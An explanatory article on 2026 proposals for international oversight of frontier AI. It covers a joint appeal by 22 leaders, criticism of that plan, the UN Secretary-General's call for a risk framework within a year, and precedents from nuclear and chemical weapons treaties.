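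China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). It also updated its national framework for AI safety in September. But its support for the UN has required little of China so far. As long as the United States refuses such oversight, nobody will ask China to let inspectors into its data centres.

### The leaders' three-point plan

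Two days before the Security Council met, 22 leaders published a joint appeal through the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories were 18 heads of state or government, three foreign ministers and the president of the European Commission. They asked for three things:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including compulsory tests before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
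2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

The third point is the closest a large group of governments has come to asking for an inspection agency. It is still cautious, because the institution could call a meeting but the text gives it no power to stop a developer. Under the first point, companies are asked to write compulsory tests into their own protocols, but the text does not specify who would compel them.

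The plan quickly drew criticism. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) questions whether global rules can work when the United States and China have not signed. Reich (2026), in *Staatschefs fordern eine strenge Kontrolle von KI*, reports that some critics consider the plan a sham solution. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomes the leaders' calls but says the situation urgently requires practical solutions.

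The most serious of these objections is that the United States and China are absent. The 20 countries whose leaders signed have about 6 percent of the world's people and few of its frontier developers. They could make testing a condition of selling AI to their citizens, particularly if the whole EU took part, and American companies would find it expensive to give up those customers. But the signatories could not inspect a laboratory in California or Beijing, or control a model that its developer used only internally.

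### Guterres's one-year deadline

At the Barbados summit, Guterres urged UN members to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI's risks, with credible and independent oversight. Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Guterres called AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind".

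The next day Guterres told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust because governments held their makers to account, and that AI companies should face the same standard (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). The comparison is fair, but national regulators provided most of that accountability, over several decades. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline. Rafael Grossi, who has been running for the post, doubts that global governance of AI is possible.

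Governments can agree on a modest treaty within a year if they are frightened. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. Five months later, states adopted a convention requiring governments to warn others about nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. A similar convention on AI incidents would build on the channel between Washington and Beijing, and even a government that rejects global governance might want the warnings. Governments would take much longer to agree on inspections. Diplomats spent about 12 years negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it took effect more than four years after the first states signed it.
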